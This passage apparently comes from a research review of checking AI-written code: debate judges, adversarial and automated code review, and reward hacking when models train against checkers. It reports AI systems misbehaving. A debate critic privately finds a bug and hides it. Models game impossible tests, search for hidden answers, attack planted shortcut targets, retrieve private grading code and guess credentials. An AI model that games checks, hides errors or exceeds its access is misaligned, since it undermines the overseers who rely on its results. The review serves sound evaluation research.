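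### How much of the code gain came from the prompt

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense, to trace the code on an example, to reject a program only if it had a concrete failing input, and to lean toward "correct" when in doubt. Elasky and colleagues removed these parts and ran the judge again. They also tried Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters, as the judge. The macro-F1 scores on code were:

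| What the judge saw | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
| Answer and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |

With the simpler prompt, the 35B judge's gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Debate did slightly better than before, but consultancy, the baseline, improved by eight points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that made the baseline worse, so 7.3 points is the better estimate. However, the simpler prompt lowered all four of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because that judge more often wrote its verdict in a format the software couldn't read.

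Debate added even less when the stronger model was the judge. The gain was 3.3 points with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, which could be chance. A developer who can afford to use the stronger model as the judge should probably do that first. But adding a critique can help more than switching to a stronger judge, since the weaker judge with one critique did better than the stronger judge alone.

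### When debate helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is both better at classifying answers than the judge is alone and has its claims checked, not just summarized, by the judge.

The scores in the first table support the condition on the critic. The critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than the judge in the three pairs that gained from debate, and lower than the judge in the gpt-oss pair. The generator-verifier gap didn't predict as well whether debate would help, because all five stronger models were better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two whose debates didn't help.

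To see whether judges checked the criticism, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts. It recorded whether the judge did some work of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. These are the shares of correct verdicts for which it did:

| Stronger model and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
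| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the two pairs that didn't gain, the judge did much less checking once a critic was present. On code, the fall from 82% to 31% is too large to be explained by the margin of error, which is roughly 10 to 13 points for each figure. But no person checked the reviewer's ratings. The gpt-oss judge may also have had little to check. In the one gpt-oss debate that Elasky and colleagues print in full, the critic opens with "disagree" and gives no reasons.

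The five pairs can't show whether both conditions are necessary, because each pair met both or neither. The three pairs that gained included the most capable models, so general ability could also explain the pattern.

A more basic objection is that, in the pairs that gained, accepting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as using a judge. The judge's score after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. A judge adds something only if the critic might be dishonest or careless, and nobody in this experiment had trained the critic to deceive.

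### Rebuttals and a second consultant

The critic's opening speech accounted for nearly all of the benefit. In the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not measurably differ. In the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way, without improving macro-F1.

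This makes the method much cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair, judging the answer alone cost about 1.6 cents per problem, adding the critic's opening raised that to 2.1 cents, and a full debate cost 5.9 cents. These figures exclude the cost of writing the program.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether debate helped only because it used more computation. They replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own program. With the larger Qwen pair, this raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points over one consultant, a gain that could be due to chance. With the smaller pair, it lowered the score by 5.6 points. More one-sided advocacy therefore doesn't replace a critic, but the second consultant defended a different program, so it gave the judge little information about the first one. Having the judge read the same program several times and vote would be a better control.

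### Two debates in detail

Elasky and colleagues illustrate their conditions with two programming problems, in the paper and in their post *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The full transcripts in the paper's appendix contradict their account of both problems.

In the problem "Construct a tree", a program is given two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or print "No" if that is impossible. A node's subtree is the node and everything below it. The sum is smallest when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has size n and the other n − 1 subtrees have size 1, which adds up to 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only if it was less than n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it should have printed "No", because the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, but it printed "Yes" and a tree with a sum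 of 5.

The judge approved this program when it saw only the answer, and rejected it after the debate. In the transcript, the critic agrees with the program and reports "No correctness bugs found". Elasky and colleagues attribute the judge's change to the critic pointing out the 2n − 1 minimum, but the minimum appears only because some of the critic's private reasoning spilled into its speech. In that reasoning, the critic works out that the program would wrongly accept n = 2 and s = 2, considers admitting this, and decides not to because it was instructed to defend its position.

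The judge then tried n = 3 and s = 3 itself and marked both debaters wrong. It mentioned the critic's flawed trace of the smaller case, so the leaked reasoning probably prompted the test. Without the leak, it would have read two confident defenses of a wrong program.

The other problem is to find how many grid points it takes to seal off a disc of radius n. The gpt-oss critic objected to an incorrect program, but the judge approved it. The judge was right to dismiss the objection, which was false because the critic had described a different program, one that prints 4n. Elasky and colleagues describe the objection as correct. They say the program had no special case for n = 0, where the right answer is 1, and that the judge hallucinated one, but the program in the transcript does have that special case.

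The verdict was still wrong because the program had an error that nobody raised. For n of 1 or more, the program prints four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. That matches the three sample answers, but for n = 4 it prints 16 instead of 20. The critic accepted the formula as proved. The judge checked the program against the same formula, so its table of tests couldn't reveal the mistake.

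Elasky and colleagues also print in full a logic puzzle debate that resembles the tree example. The critic raised the right objection, then dropped it and endorsed the wrong answer, and the judge then found the flaw. Three debates out of more than 3,000 don't change the measured gains, but they are poor evidence that judges improved by checking sound criticism. The descriptions also drew partly on the automated review that produced the verification rates.

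### What the experiment leaves open

The judge could not run the programs and had to trace them by reasoning, which makes false objections to code easy to believe. Critics rejected a correct answer in 3% to 11% of the programming debates, compared with less than 2% of the logic debates. In the programming debates, they often did so because they traced the code incorrectly. In one debate, both debaters correctly defended a program, but the judge rejected it over a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented. Running the program on the disputed input would have exposed many of these errors.

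Faulty tests are another difficulty. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate raised the judge's rate of false acceptances from 30%, when the judge saw only the answer, to 90%. They blame the benchmark, and an automated audit did flag problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. They may well be right, but the later gains come from benchmarks they chose partly because the answers are easier to grade reliably.

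Elasky and colleagues want to use debate verdicts as training rewards, but they didn't train any of the models. A proposer that learned to win debates might also learn to hide its bugs from the critic, the problem Barnes and Christiano encountered with human debaters.

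## Does adversarial review beat a single reviewer?

Weak judges got nearly all the benefit of a full debate from the critic's opening speech alone, so one careful review may be enough for code too. But reviewers also make mistakes, so in *adversarial review* a critic challenges the reviewer's report before anyone acts on it, to try to remove false complaints and add missed bugs.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug. They then rated several reviews of the altered code, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write reviews that people would rate highly.

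CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the same kind of code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT also caught more bugs than they did, without CriticGPT's special training. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some of the libraries.

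The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. Longer reviews caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, and invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without its help, second contractors marked down only 6% of such answers. CriticGPT therefore helped find overlooked errors, but second contractors did not confirm a serious problem in about three quarters of the answers it flagged.

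### Automated reviewers in daily use

CriticGPT worked on short pieces of code and could not look at the rest of a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as unsuitable for practical use. OpenAI's later reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, can search the whole codebase and run code. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did without them.

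OpenAI also chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug caught early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. Then a comment is worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being correct. If a false alarm instead wastes another 60 minutes, perhaps because the developer changes code that already worked, the threshold rises to 54%.

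Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a rough measure of accuracy, since an author may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer. The rate was 46% on pull requests that Codex wrote by itself and 53% on those people wrote. When the researchers cut the reviewer's computation, the share of known bugs it found also fell faster on Codex's code. The same underlying model writes and reviews that code, so shared blind spots may be part of the reason.

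In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a more elaborate system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks their findings against the code's actual behavior. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The true error rate could be higher, because Anthropic doesn't report how many findings the engineers rated. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes a related service that independently reproduces every bug before reporting it and costs about $5 to $25.

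These systems still miss most bugs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already escaped the company's other checks, so they were probably harder to find than average, but outside tests give similar figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on pull requests with known defects. The best agent found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested tools including Claude Code and Codex on problems that human reviewers had raised, and they identified only about 40%.

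A clean review is therefore weak evidence that code is correct. If 20% of pull requests contain a bug and the reviewer catches a third of those bugs, a pull request that gets no complaints still has about a 14% chance of containing a bug.

Neither company has published a comparison with a single pass by the same model, so their reports can't show how much the extra agents and checks contribute.

### Attacking the review

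Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, did compare several ways of organizing a review. Their own method works as follows:

1. The main agent writes the code, which nobody may edit during the review.
2. A reviewer lists any bugs and gives a verdict of "approve" or "needs changes".
3. A critic receives the same code along with the review. It checks whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.
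4. If the critic disagrees, the reviewer responds with a revised review. This continues until they agree or reach a limit of five rounds.
5. If the reviewer found nothing wrong and the critic agreed immediately, the process ends. Otherwise the main agent edits the code and a new review begins.

The study compared this method with four kinds of review. In self-review, the model criticizes and revises its own code. With a single reviewer, a separate call to the same model reviews the code, and the main agent then edits it once. With two reviewers, each works independently, and the main agent edits once using both reports. In the panel, an earlier design called MARS, three reviewers work independently and a fourth agent weighs their reports, for up to two rounds. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

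These are the results on 105 LiveCodeBench tasks:

| Method | All tasks | Hard tasks (of 57) | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| Self-review | 77% | 35 | 1 |
| Single reviewer | 77% | 36 | 2 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | 34 | 3 |
| Panel | 82% | 39 | 5 |
| Adversarial review | 87% | 43 | 3 |

Self-review didn't help, which fits the earlier finding that self-audits rarely changed any code. More surprisingly, one or two separate reviewers didn't help either. Qiu and Gill suggest that a lone reviewer is too variable, sometimes approving everything and sometimes listing trivial faults while missing the real one.

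Adversarial review solved ten more tasks than the single reviewer. If the two runs count as independent samples, that lead is 9.5 points with a standard error of 5.3. The lead over the panel is only five tasks, or about one standard error. (One passage in the paper gives the panel 85%, but the 82% in its table matches the five-point lead that Qiu and Gill report.)

Besides using a critic, adversarial review kept producing and checking new versions of the code until one passed without objection. The single reviewer read only one version, and the main agent edited it once. A single reviewer that could reread each new version might have narrowed the gap in results.

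### Results on real codebases

For SWE-bench Verified, Qiu and Gill wrote each method as a set of instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent resolved 71.6% of the 500 issues without review, 72.6% with the panel and 75.2% with adversarial review. They left out the single reviewer because each method would take an estimated 300 hours or more to run, so we can't tell from this experiment whether adversarial review beats a single reviewer in real codebases.

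In the adversarial version, the agent also wrote a plan before editing anything. The plan identified the cause of the bug, alternative fixes and possible side effects, and the reviewer and critic examined it. The panel reviewed only the finished patch. Writing a plan, or having one reviewer read it, might account for some of the gain.

The gain is uncertain. Adversarial review resolved 18 more issues than the agent without review, a lead of 3.6 points. The standard error is 2.8 points if the runs count as independent samples, so the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors. Its lead over the panel was 13 issues, or about 0.9 standard errors.

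Paired results would give a more precise answer, because all the methods attempted the same issues. *McNemar's test* ignores the issues where two methods had the same outcome and checks how evenly the others split between them. A net lead of 18 could come from very different splits:

| Resolved only with adversarial review | Resolved only without review | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | below 0.001 |
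| 30 | 12 | 0.008 |
| 46 | 28 | 0.05 |
| 59 | 41 | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the gain would be statistically significant only if the two methods had different outcomes on about 74 issues or fewer. Qiu and Gill report only the totals, not the number of issues on which the outcomes differed.

### False consensus

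Adversarial review did worse when Qiu and Gill tested the reviews themselves. SWE-PRBench has 100 real pull requests with comments from human reviewers. GPT-5.2 matched each method's comments to the human ones, and the methods were scored by F1:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Adversarial review, first version | 0.457 |
| Single reviewer | 0.495 |
| Panel | 0.501 |
| Two reviewers | 0.503 |
| Adversarial review, revised | 0.533 |

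Qiu and Gill blame the first version's low score on *false consensus*, in which agents agree without enough evidence. In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three vague concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another speculative bug. GPT-5.2 classified three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

In another case, the reviewer approved the code, but the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer confidently dismissed the objection without citing any code, and the critic gave in, so the final review omitted the bug. The procedure ends only when the agents agree, which probably encourages a critic to back down.

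In the revised version, the critic has to choose one of three responses:

- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a reported bug. The reviewer then corrects or drops that report.
- It has a doubt but no code to support it. The reviewer must then cite code that confirms the bug or drop the report.

Suppose a reviewer writes that a patch to `kernS` "might fail on an empty string". The critic doubts this but can't find a line that handles the case. Under the new rule, the reviewer has to point to the line that would fail, or withdraw the complaint if it finds code that prevents the failure.

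Under the revised instructions, the reviewer must also include any bug that the critic adds. This would have kept the real bug in the second case, but also the speculative one in the first.

The improvement from 0.457 to 0.533 may be partly due to tuning. Qiu and Gill revised the prompt after studying failures on these same pull requests, and they didn't revise the other methods' prompts. They report no margin of error, and with 100 pull requests, the lead of 0.038 over the single reviewer could easily be due to chance. The scoring also penalizes a review for finding real bugs that the human reviewers missed.

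The benefit may not require a critic, since a single reviewer could also be required to cite code for every bug it reports. Qiu and Gill did not test this setup. Anthropic's documentation for its Code Review product similarly advises teams to require a file and line number for claims about behavior.

### One patch improved and one made worse

Two issues from the SWE-bench run show how the exchange can help or hurt. Both come from the first version of the method, which did not have the new evidence rule.

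In matplotlib, clearing a plot that shared its axes with others made hidden labels reappear, because the function that clears an axis reset too many settings. The agent without review and the agent with the panel both left that reset in place and added 45 to 50 lines elsewhere to restore the labels afterward, and both patches failed the hidden tests. In the adversarial run, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic caught it immediately. The main agent then removed the unnecessary reset in a patch of about 20 lines, which passed the tests.

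One astropy issue was a request for a new option, `header_rows`, when writing tables in a certain text format. Without review, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the tests. In the adversarial run, the reviewer asked during planning what would happen if a user called `read()` separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the issue. The main agent then added a `read()` method and removed an existing setting called `start_line`, and the patch failed.

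Qiu and Gill classify these edits as needless. But astropy's developers also added a `read()` method and removed that setting in their own fix. So the reviewer's question may have been good, and the agent may have failed because it implemented the change incorrectly.

### When a different model reviews

Every agent in that study used the same model, so the critic probably shared many of the reviewer's blind spots. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review each other's programs for 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench tasks. The reviewer read the problem and the draft once, couldn't run any code, and returned a final program.

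| Writer | Reviewer | Passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | $0.23 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |

Using McNemar's test on the paired results, Xiang and colleagues found that the two gains for GPT-5.5's drafts and the loss for Claude's were statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. A single review pass can therefore help or hurt substantially, depending on which model wrote the code and which one reviews it.

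The results don't show that reviewers from another company are better in general. Claude was the stronger programmer here, so its success as a reviewer could reflect ability rather than different blind spots. GPT-5.5 also improved its own drafts considerably. Some of the gains from review may have little to do with finding bugs, because at least one of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

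The prompt may have made harmful reviews more common because it required the reviewer to output a whole program every time, even if it found nothing wrong. On one problem, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for finding a median with a different one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to change anything. Qiu and Gill's method already separates these steps, since its reviewer never edits the code.

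### An argument that one test settled

Many critics can agree and still be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, which included security libraries, compilers and the official C++ standard. In the final procedure, some agents argue that a suspected flaw is real while others try to refute it. Most opponents see only the claim or a limited summary, so the advocate's reasoning is less likely to sway them, but one in the second stage sees the full analysis. A model from another company later challenges any claims that survive.

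In one early failure, agents reported a *padding oracle* in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A padding oracle lets an attacker decrypt a message by sending altered copies and observing how the program responds. All ten dedicated reviewers, including one that used a stronger model, confirmed the report. Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with wrong keys returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them.

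All the reviewers had assumed that a message with valid padding would reveal the real key. This is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as invalid padding does. More argument was unlikely to expose an assumption they all shared. Agarwal then made practical testing a required stage.

Critics can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In lcms2, a color-management library, they dismissed a possible overflow because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the flaw, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number.

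A critic model from another company caught some mistakes that models from one family shared. In libfuse, a library for building file systems, it found errors in 3 of 19 fixes those models had approved. But Agarwal did not remove the procedure's stages one at a time to measure what each contributed. The procedure also changed during the search, and a single expert directed it.

The agents rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws, but this rate is weak evidence of their accuracy because nobody established how many of the rejected flaws were real. Agarwal also cites earlier findings that more rounds of review can lower its quality, and that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

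### What is left at equal cost

Adversarial review used about 4.5 times as many tokens as no review on SWE-bench Verified. Qiu and Gill point out that no method they tested scored higher than adversarial review while using fewer tokens, but this is true of whichever method scores highest, no matter how many tokens it uses.

The number of agents also doesn't show how many model calls a method needs. A single reviewer takes three calls: one to write the code, one to review it and one to edit it. Adversarial review takes three calls if the first version passes without objection, and six if one simple revision is enough. A long disagreement can take ten calls on a single version before the main agent edits the code.

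With the same number of tokens, a model could make about four complete attempts at each issue. In earlier experiments with other models, choosing among four attempts by agreement added about three points on SWE-bench Verified, and letting an agent choose among three of its own attempts added 0.4 to 1.7 points. The 3.6-point gain from adversarial review is at or slightly above the top of that range, but the comparison is weak because the models differ and the margins of error are large.

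Having a stronger model write the code can be simpler than adding a reviewer. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, one attempt by Claude passed two more tasks than a GPT-5.5 draft with a Claude review, and cost about half as much. Review makes more sense when a developer already has the code, or when the stronger model is too expensive to write all of it.

Nobody has published a fair test of adversarial review. Such a test would compare it with three alternatives, all using the same model and token budget: a single reviewer that rereads each revision, a single reviewer that must cite code, and a system that chooses among several attempts. If two methods had different outcomes on 15% of issues, the test would need about 900 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.6 percentage points.

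If the measured gain is real, adversarial review used roughly as many tokens for each additional issue it resolved as 100 attempts without review. That could be worthwhile for code where a bug would be very damaging, but it is hard to justify for routine changes. Qiu and Gill suggest using the critic only when the main agent is uncertain or the patch touches risky code, though they haven't tested this.

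## What happens when models are trained against the checker?

The reviewers and debaters in those experiments checked the work of finished models, but developers also use checkers during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many programs, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high-scoring ones. A checker that works well for choosing among candidates can fail during training, because the model also becomes more likely to write incorrect programs that the checker accepts.

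### How training finds a checker's mistakes

Suppose the task is again to decide whether a year is a leap year, and the checker has three visible tests: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 is, and 1900 is not. A *special-cased* program answers yes for 2024 and no for all other years. It is wrong about every leap year except 2024, but it passes all three tests and so earns the same reward as a correct program.

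Now suppose a model faces a much harder task with equally weak tests. One attempt in 1,000 is correct, one in 100 is special-cased, and the rest fail. A developer who generates eight candidates and submits one that passes will submit a wrong program about 8% of the time. Usually nothing passes, so the developer knows the task is unsolved. In training, though, ten of every eleven rewarded programs are special-cased. If training increases correct and special-cased programs in the same proportion until nearly every attempt passes, the pass rate rises from about 1% to nearly 100%, and about 91% of the model's programs are wrong.

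A measured false acceptance rate applies only to programs like the ones it was measured on. A test that accepts 30% of a model's ordinary mistakes may accept nearly all the mistakes the model makes after training on that test. Value hacking during search is a milder form of this problem, because search doesn't change the model.

The damage should be smaller on tasks the model can already do. If half of its attempts are correct and one in 100 is special-cased, only about 2% of the rewarded programs are wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar pattern when training small Qwen models. Cheating began in two models when true performance stopped improving and in two others when true performance fell, though in those two the cheating may have caused the fall.

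### Passing tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often finished models game tests. It alters tests from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the task description. In one LiveCodeBench task, the right answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. A second version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. In either version, any program that passes must violate the description. The instructions tell the models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they find a faulty test.

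GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. The SWE-bench agents had more tools and many more files to work with, which may explain much of the difference.

Instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with the two loosest prompts. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. But the loosest prompt told the models to pass all the tests, so in some of this "cheating" they were following one half of a contradictory instruction. On SWE-bench, letting models stop and request human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

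Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, probably because they lost useful feedback. Making the tests read-only was a compromise, since models could no longer change the tests but could still fit their code to them.

A second model can read the transcripts and look for cheating, but this is less reliable on large codebases. Zhong and colleagues found that these monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

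More recent models still game impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives gaming rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems. An instruction against gaming lowered the rates to 37.5% and 20.0%.

### Do stronger models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. *SpecBench* (2026) seems to conflict with this. It gives agents a specification and visible tests of individual features, then uses held-out tests to measure how well the finished program handles realistic use. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores shrank as models improved but never reached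 zero.

Both findings can be true. A stronger model needs shortcuts less on tasks it can solve, but it is probably better at finding them on impossible tasks, where a shortcut is the only way to pass. *SpecBench*'s gap also includes ordinary incomplete work, which a model can produce without trying to exploit anything.

Exploit rates vary widely with the design of the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A rate from one benchmark therefore does not reliably predict how often a model games tests in ordinary work.

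### Looking for the answer

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models look for an existing answer when they get stuck. Each model made three attempts at each of 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The environment had no network access and contained neither the real fix nor the hidden tests. Nearly every model searched for them anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and typically after an honest attempt had stalled.

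Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that left the answer within reach. This is plausible because models from different companies behaved in similar ways, but the study observed only finished models, not their training. It may also misclassify some honest work. Its most serious category includes examining the software installed on the machine, which an engineer might reasonably do for two of the tasks, one involving a package dependency and the other a failure to link a library.

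OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, with an easier target planted in the surrounding test system as a shortcut. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI penalizes cheating during training but did not build training environments to match this test, so the improvement seems to have carried over from other tasks. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted targets on unusually hard problems.

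In July 2026, OpenAI agents retrieved private grading code, so hiding tests from an agent isn't enough. A passing result is only evidence that the code works if neither the code nor the agent that wrote it can access the grader.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that some environments meant to teach the model to use a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and that related cheating then appeared in other computer-use environments. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs. Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model, though better environments could explain part of that, because they leave fewer ways to cheat. In a separate discussion of security incidents, Anthropic says that reducing this behavior in training becomes harder as models advance.

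### Two verifiers that choose equally well

The tests in these examples had obvious weaknesses, but a learned verifier can look good by the usual measure and still be a bad reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two verifiers that read a trajectory and score it from 0 to 1. When they were used to choose among finished candidates, verifier A improved the results by 4.7 points and verifier B by 4.5. When they were used as training rewards, verifier A produced steady improvement, while training with verifier B became unstable and collapsed.

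The reason is that best-of-N depends only on which candidate gets the highest score, whereas training uses every score. Methods like the one in this study compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, and make attempts above the average more likely. Here are four invented attempts at one task:

| Attempt | A's score | A's score minus average | B's score | B's score minus average |
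|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | +0.2 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.8 | +0.1 |

Both verifiers would choose the first attempt, which is correct. But training with B would encourage both wrong attempts and discourage one of the correct ones.

Shum and colleagues use two more measures to detect this. One is *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the table, A's AUC is 1 and B's is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The real verifiers' AUCs differed by 0.095.

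The other measure is *calibration*, which is how well scores match actual success rates. If a verifier is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. To measure the error, Shum and colleagues sort attempts into ten groups by score and calculate

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of attempts in the group × gap between average score and share correct)

Suppose a verifier gives 60 of 100 attempts a score of 0.9, but only 60% of those are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 0.2, and 20% of those are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of attempts, which here is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. Verifier A's calibration error was about a third of verifier B's.

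It isn't clear how much calibration matters on its own, because verifier B was worse on both measures. The training method also subtracts the average reward for each task, so scoring every attempt 0.1 too high would be poor calibration but would not affect training. Errors that change how attempts rank against each other are likely to do more harm.

Verifiers A and B were each trained on 20,000 trajectories. A's came from several models and collections, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from a single outside model and one collection, with four failures for every success. More data also helped. A verifier trained on 500 trajectories had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

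A scorer with a good AUC can still select attempts poorly. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, an earlier scorer from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, close to the 0.783 of SWE-RM, the final verifier that Shum and colleagues built. But choosing among 32 attempts with the earlier scorer resolved only 51.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, slightly fewer than the 51.6% resolved with a single attempt, whereas choosing with SWE-RM resolved 62.0%. With 32 candidates, a single badly overrated attempt can be chosen over a correct one. The earlier scorer's context limit was also much shorter, too short to fit many of the long trajectories in full.

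### Combining tests with a learned reward

Shum and colleagues then trained an agent using both SWE-RM and tests. An attempt received a reward of 1 plus its SWE-RM score if it passed the tests, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if it never finished. An attempt that passes the tests therefore always receives at least as much reward as one that fails, but when two attempts both pass, SWE-RM can still rank a correct program above one that special-cases the tests.

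The combination resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. That gap is only about one standard error if the two results are treated as independent samples, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks:

| Training reward | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
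| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The poorly calibrated verifier hurt the trained model far more than SWE-RM helped. It also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. The row does show that a developer who picks a training reward by its best-of-N results alone could end up with a much worse model.

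### Code that persuades people

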